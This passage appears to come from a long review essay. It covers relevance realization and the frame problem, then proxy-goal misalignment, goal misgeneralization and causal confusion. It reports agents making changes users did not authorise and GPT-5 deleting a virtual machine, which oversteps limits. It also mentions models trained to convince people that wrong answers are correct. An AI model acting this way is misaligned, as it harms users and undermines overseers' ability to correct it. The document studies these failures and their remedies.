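They argue that relevance realization can't be formalized because it is itself the process of formalizing, in which an agent turns a vague situation into a definite problem. An agent has to do this before it can apply any rule. Even take-the-best, the simple rule for guessing which city is larger, works only after somebody has chosen the question and the clues. If a program chose them by searching, it would first have to determine where to search, which is another problem of the same kind, leading to an infinite regress.

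Jaeger and colleagues' second reason is that living things have a circular organisation, in which the parts sustain one another. A cell's enzymes help to build its membrane and more enzymes, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that the enzymes need. Neither could last long without the other. Jaeger and colleagues see the same mutual dependence among an organism's goals, the actions it can take, and what its surroundings allow it to do. Each action changes what is possible next, which can change which goals are worth pursuing. They conclude that nobody could write down all the possibilities beforehand.

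The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that algorithms can only model such a circular system incompletely. Other researchers have since simulated his basic model of a cell using a standard formalism from computer science. Jaeger and colleagues accept that result, but reply that a simulation repeats a calculation, whereas the parts of a cell physically build each other. For them, the question is whether a formal description could include everything about the cell.

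They draw an analogy between their argument and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any sufficiently rich and consistent system of mathematics contains true statements it can't prove. But Gödel derived his result from exact premises about formal systems, and nobody has proved a matching theorem about organisms. His result also doesn't show that people can do anything a machine can't.

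The endless search shows only that an agent can't choose everything by deliberate searching, which isn't enough to support the argument's conclusion. Dreyfus's regress of contexts similarly showed that rules can't all depend on further rules. The bacterium avoids the regress because it inherits its response to sugar, which follows a simple rule. A computer program can also start from responses that its designers built in or it acquired in training.

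### What counts as predefined

The first premise seems true, but it applies to a delivery robot as much as to a bird, since either may meet something nobody had listed. The difference between them therefore has to come from the second premise.

It fits a hand-written program well. A program that knows only the doctor's two columns, streptococcus and virus, can't represent a fish bone. It fits a language model less well. The designers choose the tokens, the layers and the training objective, but the model develops categories in training that they didn't write in. Researchers found two such categories, "Texas" and "correct answer", inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The system Wong and colleagues tested on sports questions even writes a new small model for each question, which looks very much like turning a vague situation into a definite problem.

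Jaeger and colleagues reply that the frame can be indirect and implicit, as they say it is in much machine learning. They add that a program that chooses between several frames has one larger frame. They are right in the sense that a language model's vocabulary fixes in advance every text it can write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>4,699</sup> texts of 1,000 tokens. But the alphabet predefines every English book in the same sense, and it doesn't restrict writers to subjects its inventors knew about.

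The premise is therefore false of trained networks if "predefined" means that designers listed the categories. It is true if "predefined" means only that the basic parts are fixed, but the system may still be able to find what is relevant, because it can combine those parts into categories nobody had thought of.

A defender could answer that living things change even their basic parts, as when evolution produces a new sense. This does distinguish them from a model whose learned numbers stay the same after training. But a doctor chooses an antibiotic using the senses she already has, and developers can continue training a model.

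### Goals from outside

Whether a fact is relevant to a decision depends on the goal, regardless of where the goal came from. If a company tells a driver to deliver a parcel across a river, whether the bridge is closed is relevant even though the driver didn't choose the destination. It is also relevant if the company gives the job to an AI agent.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that "reward" is only a metaphor in reinforcement learning, because a programmer supplies the target and the program has no motivation to reach it. They may well be right about motivation, since the driver could lose his job or end up in the river and the program has no such stake in the delivery. But the program could still work out which facts are relevant to the delivery without having a stake in it.

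An agent's own goals might affect what it does when its instructions don't cover a situation. A delivery driver who comes across an injured cyclist will probably stop, even though his company never mentioned cyclists, because he cares about more than delivering parcels. An AI agent has only the concerns that its training and instructions gave it. That is a good reason to give AI agents a wide range of concerns, but it doesn't show that they have to generate those concerns themselves.

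The fourth premise, that an agent's own goals come from self-maintenance, explains why sugar matters to a bacterium. It less clearly explains why a doctor worries about antibiotic resistance in strangers, or why someone goes on hunger strike. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between staying alive and other standards of good and bad is not yet well understood.

*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) agrees that agents need their own values and goals, but explores whether a robot without a metabolism could get them from patterns of sensing and acting that keep themselves going, like the habit of drinking coffee every morning. Events could then be good or bad for the robot, depending on whether they supported or disrupted these patterns. The paper suggests how to model such an agent mathematically, but acknowledges that much of this work remains. Critics doubt that the mathematics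 can represent how an organism's history changes it. The paper doesn't establish that a robot could have goals of its own, but it does show that the fourth premise needs an argument.

### Whether a simulation would behave differently

A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated cell doesn't rebuild itself. This point concerns what a simulation is and implies nothing about how well it performs. But Jaeger and colleagues also make claims about behaviour. They say that algorithms will never capture the full range of what living things do, and they call the hope of algorithmic systems that think and act like people a "pipe dream".

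*The Problem of Meaning* describes a 2020 simulation by Tschantz and colleagues in which an artificial agent learned to find food the way a bacterium does. If someone improved the agent until it changed direction exactly as often as a real cell in response to the same chemicals, nobody could tell the two apart by their movements.

Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the real bacterium, or its descendants, might one day do something that the simulation leaves out. They say such surprises needn't be frequent, only possible in principle. But they don't name a task that organisms can do and every program must fail. A program that leaves things out may still choose well, just as sailors can navigate by a chart that omits nearly every rock on the beach. To show that AI systems will choose badly, the argument would have to show that what a program leaves out is large or important, and it doesn't.

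### Weighting errors by their reliability

Other researchers think relevance realization is a computation and have tried to specify it. Many start from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself using prediction errors, the differences between the predicted and actual input. In this theory, the brain weights each error according to how reliable it expects the information to be. This expected reliability is called precision, and in simple cases it is 1 divided by the variance.

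Suppose a driver expects the car in front to be *m* metres away and it looks *x* metres away. If π<sub>m</sub> and π<sub>x</sub> are the precisions of the expectation and of what he sees, his new estimate is

$$m+\frac{\pi_x}{\pi_x+\pi_m}\,(x-m)$$

Suppose he expects the car to be 40 metres away, with a standard deviation of 5, but it looks 30 metres away. On a clear day, the distance he sees also has a standard deviation of 5, so the two precisions are equal and his estimate moves halfway, to 35. In fog, that standard deviation rises to 15, so the weight on the same 10-metre error falls to 0.1 and his estimate moves only to 39.

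In 2022 Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke proposed that this weighting is central to relevance realization. *Exploring the Mind*, an interview with Vervaeke, summarises the idea as trade-offs in precision weighting that let us ignore things intelligently. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the proposal also gives special importance to activities that reduce errors quickly. This would explain why people learning a language prefer a slightly difficult book to a children's book that holds no surprises, or to radio static, which they can never learn to predict.

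Reliability alone is a poor guide to relevance. The doctor can see the colour of the man's shirt clearly but may barely hear him mumble that he had fish for supper. An extension called active inference partly solves this problem by including action. On this theory, an agent chooses the actions it expects to keep its future prediction errors low, and its goals count among its predictions. A hungry animal predicts that it will be fed and makes this true by eating. Similarly, a doctor who predicts that her patient will recover has a reason to examine his throat instead of his shirt.

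But her model must already connect his throat with his recovery. Jaeger and colleagues object that predictive processing doesn't explain how an agent gets the right variables in its model. They also question the model's starting probabilities. The theory's defenders usually say that these hardly matter once an agent has seen enough evidence, but an organism's world may change before then. Jaeger and colleagues want to keep the theory and add a biological account of where the agent's goals come from.

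Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, argues that predictive processing has trouble with three abilities that Dreyfus emphasised. The first is a bodily sense of here and now, which tells an animal that a nearby predator is no immediate danger if it is across a wide river. The second is skill. Studies by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart suggest that chess masters can still see what matters in a position while they are busy counting. The third is abduction, coming up with a hypothesis that would explain the facts, as when Sherlock Holmes notices a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake.

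The first two seem within reach of a predictive system that has learned by moving its own body. The snake is harder to account for. Holmes can use Bayesian inference to work out how probable a snake is once he has thought of one, but inference can't add the snake to his list, just as it couldn't add the fish bone to the doctor's. Some defenders reply that the whole organism serves as the model, or that relevance is the same thing as precision weighting. Reynolds broadly sympathises with their emphasis on the body, but argues that defenders who reply this way usually concede that prediction and inference aren't enough by themselves.

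*What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines a newer account, based on active inference, that is presented as a solution to the problem of relevance. It finds that neither this account, the earlier ones, nor any other framework in cognitive science explains how agents determine what is relevant. If so, the critics of computation can't explain it either. Self-maintenance may explain why the doctor cares whether her patient recovers, but it doesn't explain how she comes to think of fish.

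### Thirteen models and a library

Language models provide a different kind of evidence, because we can ask them what is relevant. Oka (2025) turned the frame problem into a puzzle in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The model is a city guide, and a visitor wants to go to the library. The prompt lists ten facts, including an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, a car that has broken down on the street, light rain forecast for the afternoon, delayed trains, free ice cream at a shopping mall, and mimosa in bloom in a park. The model has to say which facts affect the route, which it can ignore, and which way to go.

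The puzzle then changes so that the path near the café is closed and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. The delayed trains, which had no obvious bearing on a walk to the library, now matter.

Oka gave the puzzle to 13 models five times each and scored the answers out of 60, with up to 10 points for each of six qualities, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 53.6, followed by GPT-4o (47.0), Gemini 2.0 Flash (44.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (41.0). The other nine were small open models, and none averaged more than 28. Oka cautiously concludes that some of the commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem.

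The scores are weak evidence even for that. GPT-4o was the only grader, and it graded its own answers along with the other models'. Oka hid the models' names, and GPT-4o rated o3 above itself, but no human checked the scores. One small model, Phi 3, scored 28, and a compressed version of it scored 19. Oka says the content of their answers was the same on the surface, so the difference in scores may reflect style. The prompt also includes no map, so nobody can tell whether a suggested route is good.

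A more basic limitation is that the puzzle leaves out most of what makes the frame problem hard. Whoever wrote the puzzle has already reduced a whole city to ten facts and told the model that some of them don't matter. Even R2D1, the robot that was still considering implications when its bomb went off, could have worked through a list of ten. Models do much worse when they have to discover which facts are missing, as in Ask2Decide.

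### Finding what matters and explaining how

Oka's test and stronger ones show that programs can pick out relevant facts in many situations that nobody prepared them for individually. This refutes the claim that no program can do so, but not the view of Jaeger and colleagues, who allow that algorithms can imitate parts of relevance realization. Still, each success makes the part that algorithms supposedly can't imitate look smaller.

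An agent may also find relevant information without anyone being able to explain how. A model that asks a man with a sore throat whether he has eaten fish behaves as if it had found the relevant question, but its developers may understand how it did so no better than a doctor who asks the same question understands how she thought of fish.

The explanation for a program's question matters because it affects what we can expect the program to ask other patients. Suppose two programs both ask this patient about fish. One has learned that a sharp pain on one side that starts during a meal suggests something is stuck in the throat. The other has learned that questions about fish often follow the words "sore throat" in medical quizzes. If the next patient is a child who may have swallowed part of a toy, the first program has a reason to ask what was in the child's mouth, while the second may ask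 about fish again.

Training partly explains how trained networks select relevant information, because it favours selections that help a model's predictions. This explanation resembles the kind of theory Vervaeke wanted, in which a process fits a system to its situation much as natural selection fits a population to its surroundings. It explains why a model often finds what matters, but not why it picked a particular fact for a particular patient. To explain that, researchers have to look inside the model, which so far they can do for only some prompts.

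## Harm from goals and cues that miss what matters

A system can be very good at finding the facts that matter for its goal and still do harm because the goal leaves out something people value. This is an omission error in the goal itself. A system can also learn to rely on a cue that works throughout training but misleads it when conditions change, which is usually an intrusion error.

### Speed without safety

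Suppose a delivery company has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, *s*, and safety, *q*. It wants to maximise ln *s* + ln *q*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each further unit of speed or safety is worth less than the one before, and running out of either is disastrous. But safety is hard to measure, so the company tells an AI system to maximise speed. Speed is a proxy objective, a stated goal that stands in for what the company wants and omits part of it.

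| Speed (the proxy) | Safety | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

If the company starts at a speed of 1, the system's first changes improve both speed and true utility. Someone who checked the results then would conclude that speed was a good goal. Beyond 5, each further increase in speed lowers true utility, and beyond 9 the company would have been better off without the system. Going from 9.9 to 9.999 makes deliveries only 1% faster but lowers true utility by about 4.6 points, more than going from 5 to 9.9 did.

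In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. In their model, a person always prefers more of several attributes of the world. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

They first show that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If any safety were left, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to go faster, so it would not have settled.

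Their main theorem is that the robot will end up below any given level of utility, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Among the possible states that are at least as good as the given level, one is the fastest. For a level of 0, its speed is about 9.9. The robot can still trade a little safety for more speed, and the resulting state must be worse than the given level because it is faster than every state that meets it. A robot that keeps increasing speed will eventually pass that point.

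The theorem needs the states at or above any given utility to form a closed and bounded set, which mathematicians call compact. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result must be either impossible or bad. (The delivery example fits exactly if the attributes are ln *s* and ln *q*, since ln *q* has no lower limit.)

### When an incomplete goal does little harm

Omitting an attribute is less dangerous if something else keeps it from falling too far. If the law required at least 2 units of safety, the system would stop increasing speed at 8. True utility would be 2.77, only 0.45 below the best possible.

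The conclusion also fails if more speed always makes up for the lost safety. If the company valued every unit of speed at 2 and every unit of safety at 1, however much it had of each, putting everything into speed would be best, and optimizing the proxy would lead to the same choice. The argument also doesn't apply if the attributes don't compete. A better map, for example, might make deliveries both faster and safer, so the system would not need to trade safety for speed.

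The theorem also describes the end point of optimisation, but a system that makes only a few changes may stop earlier, while the changes are still helping. Giving safety even a small weight can prevent the worst outcomes. If the company's goal were ln *s* + 0.1 ln *q*, the system would choose a speed of about 9.1, with a true utility of 2.11, which is lower than at the start but far above the worst outcomes.

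An intrusion error in a goal, which gives weight to something that shouldn't count at all, can be dangerous even when the weight is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which an agent can either pursue an end or stay at a means to it. Suppose reaching the end is worth 100 points, but the agent must then spend 99 steps earning nothing, so it averages 1 point per step. If its designers also give it 5 points for every step it spends at the means, it earns the most by staying there forever and never reaching the end.

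Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but give the system a goal that mentions only two of these. In a simulation, overall utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two the goal included. The simulation used invented formulas, so it is not evidence about any real platform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made language models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

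### A light on the dashboard

An agent with a complete goal can still go wrong by relying on the wrong cue. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that extra information can make such a program worse.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes two programs that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later, the light predicts the driver's next action very well. The first program therefore learns to brake when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause. If a pedestrian then steps out in front of the car while the light is off, the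 program doesn't brake, and so the light stays off.

The dashboard is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also cite measurements from Dequan Wang and others, who trained programs to drive in a realistic video game. A program that received the car's recent positions and an overhead view predicted the expert's actions better than one that received only the view. But when it drove, it went only 54% as far as the other program and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the number of collisions varied a lot.

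In experiments, de Haan and colleagues gave programs the previous action as extra information in several simple tasks. In the video game Pong, for example, they printed the previous action as a number in a corner of the screen. The program that received the number predicted the expert's moves better but scored worse when it played.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent responds correctly to what it learns. The brake light is good evidence of what the recorded driver will do next, so a program predicting the driver is right to use it. Once the program is driving, the light shows only what the program itself has just done, so it is no longer a good reason to brake.

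As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a program that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets and favoured those that earned the most reward. This removed most of the harm in most of their tasks. However, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these were simplified tasks in which the researchers had added the misleading cue by hand.

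### The coin at the end of the level

The second classic experiment used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

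Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the coin game, the reward omitted nothing, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But in every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same behaviour, so the rewards couldn't teach the agent which one was the goal.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was clearly wrong, because nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In a third experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected all of them before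 opening the remaining chests, as if collecting keys were itself the goal.

### Robots that take the usual object

These experiments used small networks trained for a single game, but much newer systems make similar mistakes. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each scene had an object that the robot usually had to pick up. The researchers left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the robots went for the usual object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5–13%. With real robot arms, two of the policies completed the task with the wrong object in 74% and 91% of trials, and with the right one in 6% and 3%.

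A probe could read from the policies' internal activity which object the researchers had asked for, and changing the instruction altered the movements the policies were preparing. The policies had received the instruction, but they seem to have given it too little weight. As with the agents that crossed a grid, though, a probe's ability to read a fact doesn't show that the system worked it out in order to use it.

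The policies' training helps to explain their behaviour. If the scene already determines which object to pick up, the instruction adds no information, so a program trained on such scenes may learn to give it little or no weight. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, one policy still completed 65% of the original tasks in a set where each scene had its usual object, down from 98%. In a set called LIBERO-Goal, its success fell from 98% to 12%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains that a single scene in LIBERO-Goal supports ten different tasks, so only the instruction shows which one to do.

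A robot can also follow instructions for the wrong reason. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a policy called GR00T-N1.6 had learned to move down whenever an instruction contained the word "red", because the red object had been at the bottom during training. When the researchers rearranged the objects, the policy moved towards the correct one in 100% of trials with instructions about position but only 5% of trials with instructions about colour. Guessing would have given 50%, so the policy was following a learned rule that now led it to the wrong object.

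### What an adaptable agent has to know

The brake light, the end of the level and the familiar scene all predicted the right action in training. An agent needs to know why a cue worked before to tell whether it will still work after something changes.

A patient's fever matters to the doctor because a streptococcus can cause it. Suppose she moves to a ward where every patient has taken paracetamol, and that the drug removes any fever without affecting the infection. The absence of fever is no longer evidence against infection, so a man without a fever still has a 0.3 probability of streptococcus, and she should prescribe. A doctor who had learned only that patients without a fever are less likely to have a streptococcus might wait.

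This example is adapted from Richens and Everitt (2024), *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that any agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which things affect which others and how strongly. The agent in their theorem knows what has changed but cannot practise before choosing. If it chooses perfectly after every change in a large set, someone could reconstruct the true causal model from its choices alone. If it falls slightly short of perfect, the reconstructed model is approximate. It may miss some weak causal links, and its errors grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall while the shortfall is small.

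The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose we want to know what probability of strep a doctor assigns to a man with a sore throat if he lives with an infected child. We describe imaginary wards to her, in which some fraction of the men have been placed with an infected child and the rest certainly have a virus. She can't examine anyone, and she prescribes once the probability of strep reaches 2/7. If she switches from waiting to prescribing when the fraction reaches one-half, she must put the chance of strep for the men placed with an infected child at 4/7, or 57%, because half of 4/7 is 2/7. If she always makes the best choice, 57% must be the true figure. We can find the other links in the same way, using other imaginary changes.

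Whether a cue is relevant depends on how it is connected to what the agent cares about, so an agent can't safely keep a fixed list of relevant cues when conditions change. Under the theorem, the agent needs a causal model only of the things that affect its utility, so a delivery robot can ignore a ceiling light that has no effect on its rewards. But this is dangerous when the goal is incomplete, because a system that values only speed could adapt perfectly to every change that affects speed without learning what causes accidents.

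The theorem takes the agent's utility as given, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that an agent with an accurate causal model may still have learned the wrong goal in training. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the situation they are about, such as a diagnosis. It therefore doesn't cover driving, though Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. And it describes what a successful agent must have learned, but doesn't guarantee that training will teach it. For example, recordings in which braking and a brake light always occur together may not reveal which causes the other.

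### Doubt about the goal, and asking

One proposed remedy for an incomplete goal is to make the agent uncertain about what people want. Suppose the delivery system thinks it equally likely that the company wants only ln *s* or wants ln *s* + ln *q*. Its expected utility is then ln *s* + ½ ln *q*, which is highest at a speed of 6.67. True utility there is 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22. If the system thinks there is only a 1% chance that safety matters, it chooses a speed of 9.9, where true utility is a poor result of about zero, but it goes no faster.

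Doubt also gives the system a reason to ask which goal is right, because learning the answer would raise its expected utility from 2.50 to 2.76. A system that was certain the goal was speed would calculate no gain from asking.

All of this depends on safety being on the system's list of things the company might care about, because an agent can't be uncertain about an attribute it is unaware of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences for future work, so their theorems don't show how well this remedy would work in general.

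They analyse what happens if a person regularly revises the goal. At a speed of 9 and a safety of 1, a little more safety is worth much more than a little more speed, so the company could tell the system to work on safety for a while. They prove that such revisions keep improving true utility if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks on it, and doesn't prevent the person from revising its goal. The person must also know which attributes matter most at each stage. A system that could waste resources might destroy a great deal of safety for a tiny gain in speed before anyone intervened. To be sure of avoiding a loss, the person would have to switch it off at once.

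Language models that use tools often fail to ask about ambiguous requests, even when instructed to. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one, the user asks the model to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails have that subject. The instructions told the models to ask if a request was ambiguous. In 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks, they made a change without asking. Across all the tasks, 15.2% of runs included a change that the user hadn't authorised, and so did 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful.

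A rule that required confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% in the three models tested, but their task completion rates also fell by 13–17 percentage points. Whether the rule is worth using depends on which changes it prevents. An email to the wrong customer may do more harm than several unfinished tasks, while an unneeded comment on an internal ticket probably does less. The experiment didn't measure how severe the harm was, and on ambiguous tasks it didn't include the conversation that would follow a model's question.

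Asking an expert helped with causal confusion in de Haan and colleagues' programs in two simple control tasks, but it didn't work in the video games. It would have done little for the robots that picked up the wrong object, because they already had a clear instruction and acted against it.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers can also discourage an agent from changing things that its goal doesn't mention. In the simplest version, the agent must keep every omitted attribute as it found it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility. Suppose the delivery company starts with a speed of 1 and a safety of 1, leaving 8 units unused. The system can raise speed to 9 while safety stays at 1, and true utility rises from 0 to 2.20. The company would gain more if the system also used some of the units for safety. If the company had started with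 a speed of 1 and a safety of 9, the system couldn't raise speed at all, because no units would be left.

Combining this restriction with regular revisions solves the problem in their model. At each stage, the person tells the robot to trade only between the attribute that currently matters most and the one that matters least, and the process converges on the best possible state. But somebody has to identify the omitted attributes to hold them constant, and if the designers could list them, they could often have put them in the goal.

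A more general penalty would apply to any change in the world, but then someone has to decide what counts as a change. Switching off Fodor's fridge stops every particle in the universe from being a fridgeon, and a useful penalty would have to ignore this while still counting a broken vase. Each office task avoided this problem by including a list of permitted changes. But when three annotators checked a sample of the changes, they reached no clear majority on some of them. On the 78 where they did, the majority matched the official verdict in 72 cases.

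Penalising a side effect also requires detecting it. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested AI judges on recordings of agents using computers. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of harmful side effects, and Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labelled 12.1% of the side effects. These figures count a judge as wrong even if it flagged a problem but put it in another category, so the judges probably missed fewer side effects than the figures suggest. A training method that relied on the labels would still penalise the wrong thing in those cases.

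Some side effects can't be undone. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine in a benchmark with tasks on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Requiring a person's approval before actions like this seems safer than relying on a penalty afterwards.

Penalties wouldn't correct the CoinRun agent's behavior, because running past the coin harmed nothing. They wouldn't help much with the robot arms either, since picking up the wrong object changes the room about as much as picking up the right one.

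### Training that separates the cues

The most direct remedy for a misleading cue is to include training cases where the cue fails. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find a coin anywhere in a level after training with coins only in the rightmost 20%. The remedy worked less readily in mazes. When the goal could be anywhere in a region in one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

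Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a few varied cases may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose a mouse can earn up to 1 point per maze by finding cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. If the mouse always goes to the corner, it loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.02 points of the best average score, the mouse may well end up with this habit. In mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, it could then lose almost all the available points.

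Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead have a second program choose the training mazes, looking for those in which the mouse falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is far from the corner, so it will keep meeting such mazes until its behavior changes. The program therefore selects mazes by how much reward a mistake would lose, even if those mazes are rare. The researchers prove that a mouse trained almost perfectly in this way can't fall far short of the best policy under any mixture of the available mazes. In experiments with simple grids, current versions of the method were more reliable than choosing mazes at random, but they didn't always work.

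The proof assumes that the designers can produce the informative mazes and reward the mouse correctly in them. If they never thought to move the cheese, no method of choosing among their mazes will reveal the problem. More varied training doesn't fix an incomplete goal either. A delivery system trained on every kind of road but rewarded only for speed will learn to sacrifice safety on all of them.

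An obvious change for the robots that ignored their instructions is to pair each scene with many different instructions, so that a robot can't infer the task from the scene alone. Robots depended heavily on instructions in LIBERO-Goal, which suggests that this would help. *CofactVLA* (2026) describes another approach, training a robot policy to rely less on visual shortcuts. The resulting policy completed a task against an unfamiliar chequered background where π0.5, one of the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested, failed. However, this is a single example chosen by the method's own developers, and it tests whether the robot can ignore a background, which is easier than picking up an object it has learned to pass over.
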